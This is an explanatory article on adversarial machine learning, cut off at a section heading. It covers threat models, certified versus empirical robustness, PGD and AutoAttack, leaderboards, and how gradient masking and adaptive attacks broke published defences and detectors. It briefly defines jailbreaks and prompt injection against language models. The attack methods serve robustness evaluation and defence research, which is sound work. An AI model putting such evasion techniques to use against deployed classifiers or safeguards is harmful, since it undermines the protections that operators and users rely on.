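# Theory and Experiment in Adversarial Machine Learning: What Is Proved and What Is Found by Search

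## What are adversarial attacks, and what would count as proof about them?

Adversarial machine learning studies adversarial examples and defences against them. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered or chosen so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. It can be a photograph with faint added noise that an image classifier labels as a different object, a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), or text planted in a web page or e-mail that a language model then follows as an instruction (a prompt injection). Some knowledge about these inputs comes from theorems, but most knowledge about whether a particular defence works comes from running attacks and counting how many succeed.

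Spammers were evading learned filters well before deep learning, and early research on evasion dealt mostly with simple classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended evasion attacks to any classifier with a differentiable score. They started from a malicious file and moved its features in small steps against the gradient of the detector's score (the direction in which the score rises fastest), staying within a maximum distance of the original. They tested the attack on PDF malware detectors that counted keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten got almost every malicious file past a linear detector.

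In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found them in deep image classifiers, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes the network give x + r that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. One small network trained on handwritten digits misclassified every training image after tailored changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, so testing with noise would have missed the weakness.

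### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) connects this requirement with making the claim falsifiable. Without a threat model, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, usually the only goal that matters is making a malicious program look harmless.

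For images, researchers commonly confine the attacker to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original under a stated measure of distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) takes this as the standard evaluation budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Even so, the ball around a single photograph contains something like 10^3780 distinct images, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with up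 to 17 permitted settings each.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more realistic freedom. However, a model that withstands every change within 8/255 may still misclassify a slightly rotated image. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the stated limits, so an adversarial example from outside the ball is worth reporting but does not break a defence that was never claimed to cover it.

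A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the cases in between grey-box. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, because extra knowledge never hurts an attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which allows only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, to stay hidden. They also insist that the attack be adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of the particular defence and aimed at it.

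### Upper and lower bounds

Fix a classifier f, an input x with true label y, and a radius ε. To call f robust at x is to claim that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A single δ that changes the model's answer refutes the claim, and anyone can check this by running the model once. A search that finds no such δ does not prove the claim, because the search may have missed one.

In 2013, a search by Biggio and colleagues missed adversarial examples that existed. Their neural networks at first seemed much more robust than their linear detectors, because the networks' score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the features of known harmless files, the search could continue, and it evaded the same networks far more often. Researchers call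 it gradient masking when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but adversarial examples remain.

Attacks therefore give upper bounds on robustness. Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no input in a stated set around a given input changes the model's answer. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3 from a correctly classified input, and a certificate covers every input within distance 0.1, then the nearest adversarial example is more than 0.1 and at most 0.3 away.

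The same goes for whole test sets. Suppose a classifier still gets 550 of 1,000 test images right after an attack. A verifier, a program that tries to construct certificates, succeeds on 300 of those 550. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack, is then 55%. Certified accuracy, the share both classified correctly and certified, is 30%. The true figure is between 30% and 55%, because 250 images are undecided. Papers also report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack reaches its goal. This is the same sort of measurement from the attacker's side.

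The upper bound can be far too high. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with established ones and, for one handwritten-digit network, reported a bound more than 22 percentage points lower than the one from a standard gradient attack. The network's developers had used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training inputs.

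A measured robust accuracy is harder to discredit than a proof. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius falsifies a certificate, whereas a reported robust accuracy already allows for failures, so one more does not refute it. On a test set of 10,000 images, one newly broken image lowers the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so a critic needs an attack that works on many images.

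### Where search and proof coincide

For a linear classifier, the upper and lower bounds are equal. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b is positive, and an input has a score of 1. Changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the attacker must lower the score by at least 1 to change the output.

If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the attacker gets the largest possible drop, 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, by subtracting ε from both. The boundary is therefore at ℓ∞ distance 1/7. Under ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the drop at ε√(3² + 4²) = 5ε. Moving directly against the weights attains this cap, so the boundary is at distance 1/5, reached by the step (−0.12, −0.16). Under ℓ1, the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the larger weight, which gives a drop of 4ε and a distance of 1/4. Biggio and colleagues saw this ℓ1 pattern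 in their PDF experiment, which limited the total number of added keywords. Their attack on the linear detector kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached an upper limit, then went on to the next.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general formula. The ℓp distance from x to the boundary of a linear classifier with weights w is

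|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a linear classifier with weights w, Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, limits how far a change δ to the input can move the score. The inequality is a certificate because it rules out every change too small to cancel the score's margin. The attack is the smallest change that does cancel it, for which the two sides of the inequality are equal. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) states the ℓ∞ case as a theorem and proves it in two sentences. The theorem is that if the margin exceeds ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, no change of size ε alters the answer.

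The attack itself takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

In the example the signs are (−1, −1), so a single step is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. With n weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε, which explains why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because no stronger attack of that size exists against this model, it is provably robust to attacks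 of that size on each image it still classified correctly.

### What a deep network loses

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same step to a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and got an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits. Here the step's failure on the other 10.6% of images doesn't prove that the network is robust on them, because a different attack of the same size might succeed.

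The gradient gives the slope of the score only at x. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so it determines how the score changes across the whole ball, but in a deep network the slope varies from point to point. A gradient attack can therefore fail even on a network with a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Let the score be 1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.1) and the input x = 0. The slope there is zero, so the gradient-sign step does not move the input, and the linear formula puts the boundary infinitely far away, although the score turns negative just past x = 0.15. In one dimension, trying a few random starting points would make the attack succeed, but an attacker has no such assurance in 3,072 dimensions.

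Szegedy and colleagues noted that their search would find the closest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips where the search could get stuck. Neural networks are not convex in general, so the search finds only an approximation.

Researchers disagree about how close trained networks are to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to attacks that need little computation because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea by tracing the line from an input to its gradient-sign adversarial example. The two ends lay in different linear regions of the network, and the line crossed more boundaries between regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That may be too strong,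 since counting boundaries does not measure how much the slope changes at each one, and a function whose slope changes only slightly can still be close to a straight line. Being close to linear is enough for an attacker, but a proof that treats the network as linear also needs a bound on the error.

Robustness under different norms is also harder to compare when the decision boundary is curved. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots the share of inputs an attacker can get misclassified against the perturbation radius allowed. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes this curve. For the boundary x₂ = x₁², the paper constructs points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from the boundary but at various ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, so robustness under one norm can mislead about robustness under another.

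### Why testing cannot secure a model

Goodfellow and Papernot distinguish testing from verification in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017). They define testing as running a system under various conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving convincing reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a wide range of situations. A test that finds n failures establishes that at least n inputs fail, but a defender needs to know that at most n do. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence.

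Ordinary machine learning can rely on testing because nobody chooses the inputs to make it fail. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK* that the standard guarantee of learning theory concerns average loss over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier can have perfect accuracy in that sense and still be wrong throughout a region of probability zero, and an attacker can choose inputs from that region. Random trials are also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

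Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary deliberately tries to make a system misbehave and fails, this is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave by chance either. They call robustness a "negative goal", since it requires that no attack work, and treat failed adaptive attacks as the grounds for believing in a defence. This is a fair description of how confidence builds in practice, but that confidence depends on how well people searched for attacks. Later in the same post, Goodfellow and Papernot recommend CleverHans, their library of reference attacks, and write that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", although by their own argument it shows only that this attack failed.

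They also acknowledged that verification would leave gaps. Verifiers in 2017 proved that a model's answer stays constant in a small neighbourhood of one given point, but nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs around which the answer ought to be constant. Researchers choose small norm balls because people agree that everything inside has the same class, but the true region of constant class is presumably larger and irregular. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, in part because users expect more of a "guaranteed" model than a certificate provides.

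### Four kinds of theorem

"Provable" covers at least four different things in this literature, and people often run them together.

A certificate applies to one model, one input and one stated set of changes, so it does not carry over to a retrained model. It proves only that the model's answer stays the same under those changes. That answer can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only certified answers that are also correct. A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time.

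An existence theorem shows that adversarial examples must exist for a whole class of models or for any model. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states a result about one architecture, while *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives a minimum error that any classifier must have under attack. Such a theorem need not provide a method of attack, and it does not conflict with certificates. If every classifier must err on at least 10% of inputs under some threat model, certificates remain possible for up to 90% of inputs.

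Hardness results are about computing time. They show that no efficient algorithm can do some task, such as learning a robust classifier or detecting adversarial examples, even where a solution exists. These results are often proved using cryptography, and *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the basic argument for ordinary learning. Anyone can encrypt messages with a public key to produce unlimited pairs of ciphertext and message. An efficient learner that could predict the message from the ciphertext would break the encryption, so if the encryption is secure, no such learner exists. The monograph adds that the data in this proof are encrypted random messages, which look nothing like natural images or text.

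Worst-case hardness also gives limited protection against attacks. Szegedy and colleagues described finding the exact closest adversarial example as a hard problem, but they found very close ones for every image by approximation. Hardness hampers defenders more, because exact verification of ReLU networks is also hard, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. Certified defences therefore use approximations, which may fail to certify a robust point.

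A design guarantee comes from how the whole system is built, and it holds whatever the model inside does. For example, if the component of a mail assistant that reads incoming messages cannot send any, a prompt injection may fool that component completely, but no mail will go out through it. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot presented differential privacy as the example to follow. Differential privacy is a property of randomised algorithms that limits what their output can reveal about any one person's data. It assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge or abilities, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. They also pointed to cryptography, where the defender has the advantage given reasonable assumptions.

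NIST draws the same contrast between cryptography and machine learning, though it overstates what has been proved in cryptography. It describes modern cryptography as often secure in an information-theoretic sense, meaning against attackers with unlimited computing power, but everyday public-key encryption relies on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. NIST's judgement of machine learning is harder to fault. It says that the widely used algorithms have no proofs of that strength, and that developers mostly adopt mitigations because they appear to work, which leaves many of those mitigations vulnerable to new attacks.

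## How does empirical search measure robustness?

Most attacks on image classifiers are optimisation programs. Take a model with weights θ, an image x with correct label y, and a set S of allowed changes, such as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The attacker tries to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

The loss L is low when the model is confidently right and high when it is confidently wrong. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If the highest loss in S is below log 2 (about 0.69), then p stays above one half throughout S and no allowed change can fool the model. An attacker who could always find the point with the highest loss could therefore also prove robustness. Real attacks find a point where the loss is high, but it may not be the highest.

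Attacks of this kind fix the radius in advance. Minimum-norm attacks, such as the one Szegedy and colleagues used, search for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer.

### Climbing the loss

The standard fixed-radius attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. Under ℓ∞ it goes like this:

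1. Pick a random starting change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid pixel values. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check whether the model's answer has changed.
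6. Restart from another random point. The attack succeeds on the image if any restart succeeds.

As a formula, the update is

δₜ₊₁ = Proj_S( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) ).

Projected gradient descent is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the ball after four steps in the same direction. A single step of size ε from the unchanged image is the fast gradient sign method.

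Like the search Szegedy and colleagues used, PGD can get stuck at a peak that is not the highest, because a deep network's loss is not concave in δ and has many peaks. The peak PGD reaches depends on where it starts, so restarts help only if at least one of them leads to a higher peak.

A more extensive search finds more adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their own networks for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy was 95.6% against the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

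### Training against the attack

That network owed its robustness to adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and E is the average over images and labels. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low after the worst allowed change. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the attacked images as ordinary training data. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a ball of radius 8/255.

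Danskin's theorem justifies holding δ fixed while computing the gradient with respect to the weights θ, even though the worst δ changes when the weights change. Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum is the gradient of the loss at the δ that attains the maximum. A step in the opposite direction therefore reduces the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their problem does not meet the theorem's conditions, because networks with rectified linear units are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is not solved exactly. Training with an inexact solution can increase the true worst-case loss. For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and two possible changes,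 δ₁ with loss 1 + θ and δ₂ with loss 2 − θ. At θ = 0 the worst change is δ₂. If the search finds only δ₁, training lowers θ. At θ = −0.5 the measured loss has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the true worst-case loss has risen from 2 to 2.5.

The argument that this does not happen in real networks is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the peaks had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher peaks than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attackers.

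The restarts show that separate runs of PGD give similar results, which is weaker evidence than it may seem. All the runs might miss the same rare peak in the loss, or fail for a common reason such as vanishing gradients, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. Still, the conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks it was about. They reported about 47% robust accuracy for their public CIFAR-10 model, and a much more varied set of attacks later lowered that figure by only three percentage points.

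Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. At large ε, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step attacks overfitted to those attacks and had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD could learn to give every image the same label.

### A standard attack with nothing to tune

If robust accuracy depends on the attack, researchers who choose the attack's settings influence their own score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate their defences incorrectly. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on a new defence without adjusting the test's settings. They traced many of PGD's failures to its loss function and fixed step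 size.

Cross-entropy is sensitive to the scale of the model's raw scores. Let a classifier give three classes the scores 10, 8 and 2. Multiplying all scores by 100 never changes its answer, but the runner-up's probability drops to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero as well, and PGD stays where it is. Croce and Hein saw this in a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. They also proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw scores:

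DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. The example gives −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25 both before and after the multiplication.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a large step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

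AutoAttack, their full test, fixes that number too and combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that also uses gradients, run against nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

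An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks are varied because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, but zero under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Across the deterministic models in the study, the DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while each of the other three was at least 59 points worse on at least one model.

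Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them, including several defences that it broke. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was within 0.03 points of the reported one, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 PGD iterations each. Most models that relied on plain adversarial training lost only a few points.

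AutoAttack measured 93.96% robust accuracy on an MNIST network with a verified lower bound of 93.32%, so a stronger attack could have lowered the result by at most 0.64 points. Few networks of any size have such a tight bound. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. AutoAttack is fixed and does not adapt to each defence, so a defence can pass because it happens to disrupt the four methods AutoAttack uses.

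### Which models the leaderboard admits

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, limited it to models that a standard attack can measure. They exclude:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels, since gradient attacks have nothing to follow;
- models with random components, since their answers and gradients vary from run to run;
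- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, since computing gradients through that process is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. The exclusions keep the ranking reliable, but they mean that a defence's absence is not evidence that it is weak.

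New leaderboard entries need a public paper, and submitters must share the trained weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. A model can appear temporarily without its weights, marked as unverified. The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so outsiders can correct the AutoAttack figure.

AutoAttack issues a warning when it may overestimate a model's robustness. The warning originated with a model whose original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was much more effective than the three attacks that do. This is a typical symptom of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues increased Square Attack's restarts from one to 30, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues the warning whenever Square Attack lowers measured robust accuracy by more than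 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The best CIFAR-10 model in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. By 2023 the record was 71.07%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unattacked images, using adversarial training on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 million synthetic ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms that even the best robust models remain less accurate on unattacked images than ordinary models.

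RobustBench still ranks this model first, and the second-placed entry shows why the extra column matters. That entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. A further attack replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, where RobustBench reports that a network with MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the further attack, below the unmodified network's 42.66%.

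The highest AutoAttack score for a model without such an addition may belong to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In their 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported that it scored 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The model is not among the leaderboard's top three, and in June 2026 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model first. The best measured robustness on this benchmark is therefore about 74 or 75%.

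Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computing could take this approach. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of various sizes and qualities, and fitted formulas for the loss. With perfect synthetic data, one of these is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. Converted into accuracy, this limit is about 90%. Reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their record-setting model used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude.

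A small human study gave a similar ceiling. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like a different object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

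If that judgement is right, the usual ball of radius 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 photographs, because some images inside it no longer belong to the original class. A sensible classifier would then score below 100%. The 90% figure is much less certain, because it comes from only three participants, all of them authors, and from images made to fool one network. As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, nobody attacked the humans directly, and an attack aimed at human vision might have lowered the human score further.

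### How much the attack code matters

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. But researchers do not always run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out the FAB attack and used a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is larger than the 0.38 points by which one 2023 model beat the previous record of 70.69%.

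Differences between programs that nominally run the same attack can be much larger. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, and included both ordinary and robust models. Each attack ran with its default settings wherever possible and could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. AttackBench kept the smallest successful change found within that limit, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

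To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's robust accuracy against the permitted size of change. A stronger attack gives a curve that falls faster and has less area beneath it. They compare this with the curve of an imaginary best attack, which gets, for every image, the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 10, so ρε₀ = 9. If the best attack's area is 3 and another attack's area is 4.5, the second attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack's final score is its average optimality over models.

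On CIFAR-10, APGD under the ℓ1 norm had an optimality score of 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. The ART version starts from five random points by default, where the original starts from one, so it used up its budget before trying smaller changes. This is more an unsuitable default than a programming error, and a larger budget would presumably narrow the gap. A low optimality score does not translate directly into an equally large error in robust accuracy. But anyone who ran ART's version with its default settings and the same budget would have thought the models considerably more robust than the original code showed them to be.

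Using an attack's original code isn't always safe either. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

Researchers can test an attack without comparing it to another by removing the limit on the size of the change. The attack should then succeed on every image, because the attacker could substitute a picture of something else. An attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, which points to a fault in the attack or its settings.

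*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces unreliable robustness claims to three practices: testing on different models with different measures, rewriting attacks without checking them against the original code, and comparing attacks that use unequal amounts of computing. It recommends choosing attacks by their optimality score. The combined best attack gives the lowest of many upper bounds on robustness, although the paper calls it the "best-known lower bound on robustness". An attack with 100% optimality would match the best of those tested on every image, but even smaller changes that fool the model could exist. None of the 102 implementations reached 100%, so even the strongest missed smaller changes that another attack found.

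## Why did so many defences pass their own tests and then fail?

The people who propose a defence usually run the first attacks on it, and many defences have looked strong in those tests but failed in later ones. Three re-evaluations between 2017 and 2020 examined 32 defences, and better attacks refuted or greatly weakened the original claims for 30 of them. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

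### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with their own targeted minimum-norm ℓ2 attack. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who has its weights, and one who knows only how it was trained and develops the attack on a copy they train themselves.

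Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

An attacker who had the weights could evade all ten defences. Grosse and colleagues, for example, had retrained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

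Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Its developers had noticed that adversarial images vary in directions in which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the black borders of MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural images and slightly above zero in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

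The hardest detector to evade switched off random parts of the network and rejected any image on which the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack combined the classifier and the detector into one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly successful defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the combined function was badly scaled for gradient descent, and switched to a loss averaged over several fixed copies of the random network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than for an undefended network, but people still could not see them.

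Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on several combinations of weak defences and finds that the combinations were not significantly more resilient than the individual defences.

### How a defence hides the gradient

Many of the later failures came from gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical defender who takes an undefended network and rounds its final scores very finely.

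To see what this does, take a classifier of CIFAR-10 images that is right as long as its score is positive. Suppose that changing the 3,072 colour values of one image by δ₁, δ₂ and so on gives the score

s = 1 − 0.02 · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₃₀₇₂).

The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Raising all of them by that amount lowers the score to about −0.93, so an adversarial example exists. Without rounding, the gradient is −0.02 for every value, and one step of the fast gradient sign method finds that example.

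Now the defender rounds the score to six decimal places. The classifier gives practically the same answers as before, but its score now changes only in small jumps. The gradient is zero between the jumps and undefined at them, so PGD stays where it started. Random starting points do not help, because random increases and decreases mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.02 when the attacker needs a shift of 1. On images like this one, a PGD test would give 100% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero.

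An attacker can easily get past the rounding in two ways. The first is to measure the slope by querying the model. Raising one colour value by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.0002, which is 200 rounding steps and so easy to detect. Repeating this for each value recovers the whole gradient. The second is to keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack that overturned MeanSparse's apparent record on RobustBench uses the same principle.

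A real defence closely resembled this made-up one. It combined many networks like an error-correcting code, and its program passed each network's output through a squashing function and then a logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these two operations and used a more stable loss, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to under 20%. They brought it below 5% by aiming at each wrong class in turn and restarting the attack several times.

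### Nine defences from one conference

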